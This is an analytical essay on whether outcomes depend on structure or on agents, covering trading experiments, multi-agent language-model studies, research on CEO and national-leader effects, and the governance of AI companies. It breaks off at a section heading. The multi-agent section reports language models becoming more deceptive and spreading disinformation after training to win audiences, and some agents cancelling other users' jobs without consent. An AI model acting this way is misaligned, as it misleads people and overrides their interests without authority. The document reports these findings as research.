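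In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993), human traders in a double auction reached 97.6% efficiency. Random programs that couldn't trade at a loss reached 98.7%, and those that could reached 78.3%. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for an error in their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. They concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

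The result arises because a buyer who values a unit at 150 picks her bid from a wider range than one who values it at 60, so she bids more on average and is more likely to get the unit. A buyer with a lower value sometimes wins, but this happens most often when her value is close to the highest, so the loss is usually small. Gode and Sunder in effect put Gary Becker's random shopper into a market with explicit rules.

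Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses isn't part of the market. No organiser knows what a unit is worth to a buyer, or has any reason to stop her from paying more than that. It is the traders who refuse to trade at a loss, so the jump in efficiency from 78.3% to 98.7% came from changing the agents. This objection seems right, but it narrows the finding without overturning it, because agents as different as business students and programs with no memory or plan still give the same efficiency, as long as none of them trades at a loss.

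Other outcomes in the same market depend more on who is trading. Gjerstad and Shachat found that prices within a trading period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 with the random programs and 1.70 with people. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), showed that the programs' average price can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand aren't symmetrical. So the market is close to agent-agnostic in its total profit, but much less so in the price at which any one person trades.

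A small change in a market's rules can make it much less efficient, even with the same traders. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all other bids and asks, so traders had to post new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, compared this with a market where old offers stay in place and each trader gets only one turn. Across 500 runs with 200 random traders, mean efficiency was 0.910 under the first rule and 0.497 under the second. The worst run under the first rule was more efficient than the best run under the second. Random traders evidently need many attempts, which only the first rule gives them.

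In other markets, it matters a good deal who trades. Duffy describes one in which the organisers replace each unit as soon as someone buys it. People still found the equilibrium price, but the random programs' prices showed no tendency to settle. As in the invented table, two kinds of agent that are nearly interchangeable under one set of rules produce different results under another.

### Replacing and retraining language models

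Language models make the substitution test easy to run, since a researcher can keep a scenario and change the model. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this with GovSim, a simulation in which agents draw on a shared resource and can exhaust it by taking too much. Each run had five agents, all using the same model. Only the largest and most powerful models kept the resource going, and the highest survival rate was below 54%.

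The agents mattered here, because the outcome changed with the model while the setting stayed the same. The structure also mattered, because communication was key to success. Someone who had tested only the weaker models of 2024 might have concluded that a shared resource collapses whichever agents use it. That would have been accurate for the models tested but a bad forecast for better ones. The survival rates themselves are now out of date.

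A follow-up, *Reproducibility Study of “Cooperate or Collapse”* (2025), examined the effect of adding an instruction that told agents that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be less to share next month. Large models could sustain the resource with or without this instruction, but smaller ones failed without it. The same change in the situation therefore had a large effect on some agents and little effect on others.

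In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) let the structure change the agents by training language models to win over simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

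The reward for pleasing an audience made the difference, so this is evidence that competition can make an agent less honest. The process resembles imitation more than selection, because the agent itself comes to behave differently. Evidence that it is agent-agnostic would have to show that models with quite different dispositions end up equally dishonest after the same training. The percentages are relative increases, so a 188.6% increase nearly triples the amount of disinformation, taking a rate of 1% to about 3% and a rate of 20% to about 58%.

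### The same models in different organisations

Two studies from late 2026 compared a single AI agent with a team of agents running on the same model. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) looked at people whose agents have to share a scarce resource. Either one coordinating agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent. In one of the paper's four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the jobs the agents completed, as a share of the best possible value.

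| Model | One coordinator | Team with messaging | Team without messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Both the model and the organisation matter here, but whether a bad structure makes the agents more interchangeable depends on how the gap between models is measured. Replacing Opus with Sonnet lowers the score by 32 points under a coordinator, 18 in a team with messaging and 5 in a team without it, so the agents look most interchangeable in the worst structure. As a ratio, the gap is largest in that structure. Opus scores 2 times as high as Sonnet under a coordinator, 2.5 times as high in a team with messaging and about 3.5 times as high in a team without it. Both measures are valid, so someone who could choose between them after seeing the results could support either conclusion.

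The models also behaved differently in the same teams. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet did so 0.59 times per run and Opus never did. But different models shared some failures. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol.

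The closest thing to an agent-agnostic failure occurred when agents placed group food orders and booked trips. One person had a special request, and some agent made a change that went against it in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on which of four models the agents used. Messages about the request were nearly always sent, but they often arrived too late for the agent that placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a small change to the platform, a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus, the request was respected in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the check. With Sonnet, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%.

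In a simulated clinic, it was harder to say what counted as structure. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients when the calendar was full. Teams of Opus agents succeeded for 70.5% of patients and a single coordinator for 84.3%, but the teams reached 95.3% once every agent had a few firm instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient only a place on a waiting list. A hospital would call these instructions a standing procedure, and therefore part of the structure. But they also change how each agent behaves, so one could equally say that the researchers had replaced the agents with different ones. Gjerstad and Shachat's dispute with Gode and Sunder is also about what belongs to the structure and what belongs to the agents, and it is best to settle that question before the experiment.

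In the second study, the agents had a common goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Either a single agent did the job, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

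With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, 5 for a fourth and 1 for a fifth. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and between 12 and 17 for the others. So the organisation mattered, because the same model did worse in a team, but how much worse depended on both the model and the task. All five models were Anthropic's, which is a narrow range of agents.

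Srinivasan and colleagues also looked for the missing control loop. A single agent usually tested the whole program, noticed when it was missing sick patients and tried to fix it, while coders in a team tended to stick to their own parts. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The analysis is weakened because the model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

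Stronger evidence for the explanation came when the researchers restored the loop. They had the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent or better, which group chat and mutual review did not reliably do. Every coder in a team ran on the same model, so the improvement must have come from the role and the document rather than any special quality in the agent given the role. On the news task, the remedy worked for most models, but the link between testing, fixing and safety was clear for only one of them.

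None of these teams could go bankrupt, lose customers to a better-run team or dismiss its manager. The experiments are therefore good evidence that rules and roles can change what the same agents achieve, but much weaker evidence about selection and replacement, which may take years to take effect.

### Can any event count as structural?

A sceptic might reply that none of this matters much outside the laboratory, because anyone can give a structural explanation of a past event. They can attribute a company's rushed product release to competition, or a delayed one to fear of lawsuits. If structural and agent-focused accounts of the same event are compatible, as Critch holds, then being able to give a structural account is no evidence that the outcome would have been the same with different agents.

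The remedy is to state beforehand what would refute the claim. In the cleaning example, the claim would be false if a commercial firm had the contract at the end of the sixth year and was paying a fifth more than the minimum wage. A defender might then say that the firm was unusual, that the city had quietly begun to care about quality, or that wages would fall by year eight. Any of these could be true, but each changes the range of agents, the structure or the time window. The original claim has still failed, and the defender has to test the revised claim on new cases.

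A test should also take into account how likely the outcome was anyway. A forecast that some AI company will release a more capable model within a year could come true under almost any theory of what drives the industry, so its success would hardly favour the theory that leaders don't matter. It would be more useful to forecast something that people who believe in leaders and people who believe in structure disagree about, such as whether a company will keep its long testing period after its cautious founder leaves.

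Claims that a leader mattered are also hard to test, because a biographer can trace almost anything a company did to its founder's character after the fact, including two opposite decisions in the same year. Such a claim implies that someone else in the founder's place would have acted differently. Anyone who makes it should be able to say who the replacement might have been, which decision would have changed, and what result would prove the claim wrong.

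## How much do leaders matter in ordinary companies and countries?

Researchers approximate the substitution test in real organisations by comparing one company's results under successive leaders, following managers from one employer to the next, or studying what happens when illness or death removes a leader at a time nobody chose.

### Dividing up the differences in profit

The oldest method is variance decomposition, which divides the variation in profits across companies and years among its possible sources. A researcher first estimates how much of the variation goes with the calendar year, since a recession hurts almost every company, and then how much goes with the industry and the particular company. Suppose a company earns 9% on its assets throughout one chief executive's tenure and 4% throughout the next one's, after allowing for the year. The method attributes that difference to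 the chief executives and treats any remaining variation as unexplained.

Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research in 1972 with a study of large corporations. People commonly cite it as the main evidence that circumstances leave leaders with little influence. Thomas (1988) argued that this was a misreading, and that the study and its successors had consistently shown that individual leaders make a difference. His own study of large British retailers supported that conclusion.

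*Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017) gives Craig Crossland and Donald Hambrick's 2007 results as typical. The year accounted for 3.6% of the variation in return on assets, the industry for 11.8%, the company for 19.1% and the chief executive for 13.4%, with about half unexplained. The chief executive therefore accounted for about as much of the variation as the industry.

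These shares depend on the order in which the researcher enters the sources. In Quigley and Graffin's data, the chief executive's share was 18.0% when they entered it last and 52.8% when they entered it first. The method can't distinguish a company that has always had good leaders from one that is good for other reasons, so any variation that could belong to either source is assigned to whichever is entered first. Researchers usually enter the company before the chief executive, so if a founder's routines still help the company decades later, that benefit counts toward the company's share.

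### How much of the effect is luck?

Suppose that a company has two chief executives for four years each, and that its profits are pure luck. One of the two will still have the better average. On average, a seventh of the variation in the company's profits, about 14%, will appear to come from the change of leader. With *k* leaders over *n* years, the expected share is

(*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

so short tenures make the illusion worse.

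In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) tested how much of the measured effect of chief executives could be due to chance. In American data, chief executives appeared to account for 17.7% of the variation in company results. Fitza then replaced every company's results with random numbers, which no leader could have influenced, and the measured effect still averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation was clearly distinguishable from chance.

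When Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise, they got 18.0% with real data and 11.0% with random numbers. The second figure can be predicted by counting, because each additional chief executive gives the analysis one more number to adjust, which lets it fit a little more noise. Their data covered 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies over 20,348 company-years, so there were 2,228 more chief executives than companies, and 2,228 / (20,348 − 1) is about 11.0%.

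Researchers can remove this error because it is predictable. A standard correction for the number of adjustable quantities reduced the effect to 13.0% in the real data and to zero in the random data. Quigley and Graffin preferred a multilevel model, which estimates how much chief executives differ after allowing for chance variation in averages over short periods. It gave 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data. At 21.8%, replacing a typical chief executive with one who is a standard deviation better would add about 3.7 percentage points to return on assets, which is very large when the average return is under 5%.

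This answers Fitza's objection for luck that changes every year, but not for luck that lasts. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They accept that such luck could inflate the measured effect, but argue that it hides real differences between leaders as often as it creates false ones, so it should cancel out over a large sample.

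Lasting luck inflates the measured variance of leaders' effects even when it helps as many leaders as it hurts. Suppose half of all chief executives raise returns by 2 points and half lower them by 2, so the true variance is 4. If each also has lasting luck worth 1 point, good or bad with equal chance, the measured effects are +3, +1, −1 and −3 in equal numbers. Their variance is 5, which is a quarter too high.

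Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method is used. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, found that conclusion unwarranted too. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, found a much larger effect by refining how the method measures a company's circumstances, and Quigley and Hambrick (2015) found that the effect had grown considerably in the United States. After fifty years of research, there is still no agreed estimate of the effect's size.

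For forecasting, the more useful question is whether information about the chief executive improves predictions of results that weren't used to build the model. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, tested this with 1,245 firms and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years. Adding information about the chief executive to the firm data barely improved the predictions, and close to a hundred alternative models gave the same result. Chief executives may still affect results, because a few years of data are too few to measure one person's effect precisely. But a chief executive's track record is unlikely to help a forecaster much.

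### Managers who move, fall ill or die

Another approach is to follow managers from one firm to the next. If a company borrows heavily under one executive, and her next employer starts to borrow heavily once she arrives, the habit is probably hers. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked top managers this way and found that individual managers explained a significant part of the differences in how firms invested, financed themselves and organised their work.

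The method's weakness is that boards choose whom to hire. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone known for expanding companies, so the hire coincides with the expansion but doesn't cause it. The finding about performance and policies may also be fragile, since Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) report in *Good and Bad CEOs* that Fee, Hadlock and Pierce could not replicate it in a larger sample.

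*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses records of every Hungarian firm from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with invented ones, which were assigned random dates in firms where the same person stayed in charge. Firms seem to do better or worse after the invented changes too, purely by chance, and these differences show how much of the apparent effect of real changes is noise. After this correction, a chief executive better than the last one raised the firm's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%.

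Studying illness avoids the problem that boards choose when to change chief executives, because the company keeps the same chief executive but temporarily loses her attention. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital.

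Poor company performance might cause a chief executive's illness, or she might put off treatment until business is quiet. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress, and with the deadliest diseases, for which people are unlikely to delay treatment. Their findings held. But a hospital stay removes a chief executive without replacing her, and a firm that does badly in her absence may do equally well under any qualified successor. The Danish evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that firms need a chief executive than for the claim that they need a particular one.

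Deaths in office come closer to the substitution test because somebody else takes over. In the May 2026 version of their study, Jenter and colleagues examined 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. Sudden deaths had a small effect on average. Share prices fell 1.72% on the day of the announcement, and average operating performance didn't change significantly afterwards.

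These averages combine large effects in both directions. Share prices fell by at least 13% after a tenth of the sudden deaths and rose by at least 11% after another tenth. Investors also seemed to judge the effects of the deaths well. In the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions, failures over the next three years were 8.5 percentage points more common than in similar companies. In the third with the best reactions, they were 5.7 points less common.

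This method compares the chief executive who died with whoever the board was likely to appoint, so it provides little evidence of what an outsider with different aims would have done. Share prices also reflect the cost of the handover and the successor's pay, although Jenter and colleagues found that neither explained much.

### National leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to countries. They found 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000 and whose countries had usable growth figures. They left out assassinations because economic trouble might provoke them. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

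Growth was no more likely to rise than to fall, but the changes were unusually large in both directions. Their variance was 1.312 times what one would expect from the ordinary ups and downs of the same countries. From this ratio, *J*, one can estimate how much leaders differ:

θ = σ √[(*J* − 1) / (*T*(1 − ρ))]

Here θ is the change in yearly growth from having a leader one standard deviation better, σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth (about 6 percentage points), *T* is the number of years measured on each side of the leader's death (five), and ρ is the correlation between a leader's quality and her successor's. If the two are uncorrelated, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16% richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

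If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, with ρ at 0.5, the same data imply an effect of about 2.1 points. If every successor were an exact copy, the deaths would change nothing, so the test would find no effect even if leaders were very powerful.

The result depended heavily on the political system. Among autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, assuming a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's. The effect was especially strong in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect among democratic leaders. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, and the overall effect disappeared, as it should.

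Splitting 57 deaths into groups leaves few cases in each, so finding no effect in democracies doesn't show that there is none. Autocracies also differ from democracies in ways other than the limits on their leaders, such as how leaders gain power and how easily a country can remove a bad one.

Showing that leaders matter in general is also much easier than identifying which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual national leaders and found that few were statistically significant. This is compatible with the finding that leaders matter in general. If someone tosses each of a hundred coins ten times, the combined results may show that some of the coins are biased, even though ten tosses are too few to tell which.

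### Why founders may matter more

Founders often have more votes than later chief executives and fewer settled routines to work around. Much of the knowledge a young company relies on may also exist only in its founder's head. And if the company is growing quickly, many of its decisions have no precedent.

Dessein and Santos give another reason in *Managerial Style and Attention*. In complex environments, managers divide their limited attention in a way that magnifies small differences in expertise, so two slightly different managers may end up with very different companies. In simpler environments, the way they divide their attention reduces those differences.

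The evidence from deaths mostly agrees. In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, Becker and Hvide (2022) used Norwegian tax records to study nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs who died. They counted anyone who owned at least a tenth of the firm when it began as an entrepreneur, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Small startups were more likely to close after the death. Larger ones tended to survive, but their sales were about 60% lower on average. Becker and Hvide attribute this to something special about the entrepreneurs, because the disruption of changing leaders did not seem to explain it.

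*Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) compared about 25,000 US startups that lost a member of the original team with closely matched startups that didn't. Losing a founder sharply reduced a startup's chance of survival. But losing an ordinary employee from the first year also lowered employment by 8% and revenue by 12%, and the damage lasted at least ten years. After the death of someone who joined in the second year, startups recovered within two or three years. So founders probably matter partly because they are there early, while people are still working out how the company does things.

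Founders' greater influence can also do harm. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 5.92% over four days when founders in the youngest third of chief executives died suddenly, but rose by 7.04% when the founders were in the oldest third. A founder whom nobody can dismiss may keep a good company on course for years, but may also stay long after investors would prefer someone else.

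None of this shows that another founder would have built a different kind of company. A 60% fall in sales after a founder dies shows that she was hard to replace, but not whether a rival with the same product would have picked up her customers.

### Profit, strategy and the shape of an industry

A leader could affect her company's profit, its strategy, or the structure of the whole industry, and we may learn little about one of these effects from evidence about another. For example, two bank managers might earn very different profits but install cash machines in the same year.

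Most of the company studies measure profit or something close to it, and there is less evidence on strategy. Bertrand and Schoar found differences between managers in investment and borrowing, and Jenter and colleagues found unusually large changes in dividends and cash holdings after chief executives died suddenly, so some successors do change policy. But the chief executive may not be the one who decides strategy. *CEOs and Firm Performance* assumes that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives make only the operational ones. Its 3% estimate therefore reflects how well someone runs a company whose direction others have set.

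We can learn almost nothing from the company studies about leaders' effects on whole industries. A brilliant new chief executive at one of ten equal-sized companies might raise its sales by 20% entirely by taking customers from the other nine. Every method above would record a large effect, even though the industry would be selling the same amount of the same product as before.

These methods can also miss a leader's influence on a whole industry. A leader whose company earns ordinary profits might persuade a government to regulate her industry, or invent a practice that every rival copies. Variance decomposition would attribute the result to the industry, or spread it over all the chief executives in office at the time. Studies that compare a company with similar ones would subtract it. So this research provides no evidence either way about whether leaders can redirect an industry.

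The national evidence is more relevant to the question, because a government sets the rules that companies face. Samora Machel nationalised all private land in Mozambique and ran a one-party state. After he died in an air crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and multi-party elections, and average growth rose from −7.7% to 2.4% a year. One case could be a coincidence, and the war that began under Machel also ended under his successor. Across all 57 deaths, Jones and Olken found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, but at best ambiguous changes in taxes, public spending and trade policy. An individual can therefore change some of the structure that constrains everyone else, at least in an autocracy.

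### A starting point for forecasts

Someone who learns only that a large, established company has a new chief executive should widen the range of her forecast but barely move its centre. The deaths of American chief executives and of national leaders changed average results very little, but made unusually good and bad results more common.

How far to widen the range depends on what limits the new leader. Where owners set the strategy and a board can dismiss the chief executive, the Hungarian figures of 2% to 3% are a reasonable guess for her effect on the firm's performance. Bennedsen and colleagues found larger effects in growing firms, family firms and firms without a board, and the effect was also large in the Norwegian startups that lost their founders. A forecaster studying an AI company should therefore find out who controls the votes and who can dismiss the chief executive before spending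 much time on the chief executive's character.

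## Have AI companies become alike despite different founders?

The leading AI companies have become much more alike in how they raise money and what they sell than in who controls them. Their founders had different aims. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that would give its research away. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed about safety and the company's direction. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, accused OpenAI in court of abandoning its purpose. By 2026 all three companies sold chatbots and access to their models, and spent far more on computing power than donors were likely to give.

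The table compares nine companies. Most are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Company | Founding purpose | Legal form | Main sources of capital | Products | Weights | First safety framework |
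|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benefit humanity, free of financial aims (2015) | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank, Microsoft and others | ChatGPT, coding agent, model access | Main models closed, some open | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI safely (2021) | Listed public benefit corporation with a trust | Public shareholders, Amazon, Google, chip suppliers | Claude, model access | Closed | 2023 |
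| Google DeepMind | "Solve intelligence" (2010) | Part of Alphabet | Alphabet's revenue, mostly from advertising | Gemini, model access | Main models closed, smaller ones open | 2024 |
| xAI | Understand the universe (2023) | Part of SpaceX | Private investors, then SpaceX | Grok, model access | Some older models open | 2025 |
| Meta | Open research (lab opened in 2013) | Listed company under its founder's control | Advertising revenue | Assistant in its apps | Llama models open, more selective since 2025 | 2025 |
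| Safe Superintelligence | Build safe superintelligence before any other product (2024) | Private company | Venture investors | None planned at launch | None released by end of 2025 | None by end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | Make AI easier to understand and adapt (2025) | Public benefit corporation | Venture investors, Nvidia | Tool for adapting models | First product adapts open models | None by end of 2025 |
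| DeepSeek | Research towards general AI (2023) | Private company | A Chinese hedge fund | Chatbot, model access | Open | None by end of 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Extend a commerce and cloud business | Listed company | Commerce and cloud revenue | Assistant, model access | Many open, some of the best closed | None by end of 2025 |

### OpenAI turns to investors

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Donors had pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that money in the next few years. On an early mission page, it promised not to keep information private for private benefit, though it expected to eventually keep some technologies private for safety.

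The budget was soon out of date. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise them. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. OpenAI also listed the dangers that worried it, including an out-of-control economy that grows without improving human lives, which is close to Alexander's ascended economy.

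OpenAI had about 100 staff at the time and was developing technology rather than products. In June 2020 it launched its first commercial product, which gave other companies access to its language models.

OpenAI would probably have turned to profit-seeking capital even if Musk had led it instead of Sam Altman, who became chief executive and did so. There is a little evidence for this. Musk had wanted to lead OpenAI, but according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he left in 2018 after failing to persuade his colleagues to merge with Tesla or to create a for-profit entity under him that could attract the necessary investment. His leadership would perhaps have changed a great deal else.

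Both men also wanted OpenAI to stay at the frontier. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) argued that people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come soon had to raise this money if they wanted to influence how it went. It added that OpenAI's founding statement would mainly attract people who thought AGI might come soon. Someone content to study small models would not have needed billions of dollars, but was unlikely to be running OpenAI. OpenAI therefore needed capital partly because computers were expensive and partly because of an aim its founders had chosen.

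### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. No one had the formal power to overrule them, but five days later he had his job back and three of the four were leaving the board.

The staff had no vote, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Many of them stood to lose money if he didn't return, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. It is hard to know how much of the support was for Altman himself.

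Investors couldn't appoint or remove directors either. They could call off the share purchase, refuse to invest again or sue, and some looked into suing. But they had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns, which made their legal position weak.

Microsoft had more options. It invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. It had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. It offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest, and then to any colleagues who wanted to follow. This made the staff's threat to leave believable, because they could have continued much the same work at a company that already had the computers.

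The board had the legal power to appoint anyone, but other people controlled nearly everything the appointee would need. This is a clear example of resource dependence, as described by Pfeffer and Salancik.

Altman's firing and return at OpenAI is a much worse illustration of interchangeable leaders. If it made little difference who ran the company, 700 people had little reason to threaten to resign over his firing. A defender of the RAAP view could reply that they were protecting the company's course, which Altman represented. The board's last choice of replacement, Emmett Shear, had publicly called for AI development to slow down considerably, and he lasted about three days. That fits the idea that a structure removes leaders with different aims, but also the idea that Altman had an unusual personal hold on his staff. Shear wasn't there long enough to show what he would have done.

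The original complaint, about Altman's candour, was never really settled. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that five witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit described Altman as dishonest, and that he admitted to having "told the occasional lie".

### OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation

By December 2024 the capped-profit form was itself an obstacle. Investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the interests of shareholders, the interests of other people affected, and a stated public purpose.

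Investors had made their money conditional on changes to OpenAI's structure. Those in the two most recent rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI didn't end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that another $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

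However, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could each have blocked the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the change that October. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and SoftBank approved its investment even though nonprofit control hadn't ended. The investors' terms were therefore less rigid than they had seemed. The result was also influenced by two public officials who had invested no money.

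OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that when the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, which campaigned over the restructuring, writes in its *November update* that the Foundation can also halt a model's release. But at first, seven of the eight Foundation directors who held these powers over the company also sat on its board.

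The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the result as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. That seems a fair account of the incentives, though the directors' power to stop a release would matter a great deal if they ever used it. The courts haven't settled whether the change betrayed the founding purpose. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury found only that Musk had sued too late.

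In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round of $122 billion, 122 times what its donors had pledged in 2015. It was earning $2 billion a month at the time.

### Anthropic arrives by another road

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, four years before OpenAI became one. Much of the early money came from rich individuals interested in AI safety, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but chose not to release it. It first released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made chatbots famous.

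Three and a half years later, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In November 2026 it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total raised at nearly $120 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

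Many of these companies also have a stake in OpenAI's success. Microsoft and Nvidia invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering. It also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic and sold cloud computing to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to do things differently, thus ended up with several of the same backers and suppliers.

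Anthropic has also taken on obligations that only a very large business can meet. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fell due in the year after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion that year. It also had $131 billion in hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's reading, and expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised. It could therefore pay that year's bills several times over, but its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, which it could not cover without much more revenue or investment.

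Anthropic's investors have little formal control over the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Amazon, Google and the other strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

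The trust can formally appoint directors who would dismiss the chief executive, but its power has been weaker in practice. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported in October 2026 that one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Mowshowitz writes that since the listing plan, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. This gives Anthropic's employees a formal role in overruling the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to overturn their board's decision.

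### What made them similar?

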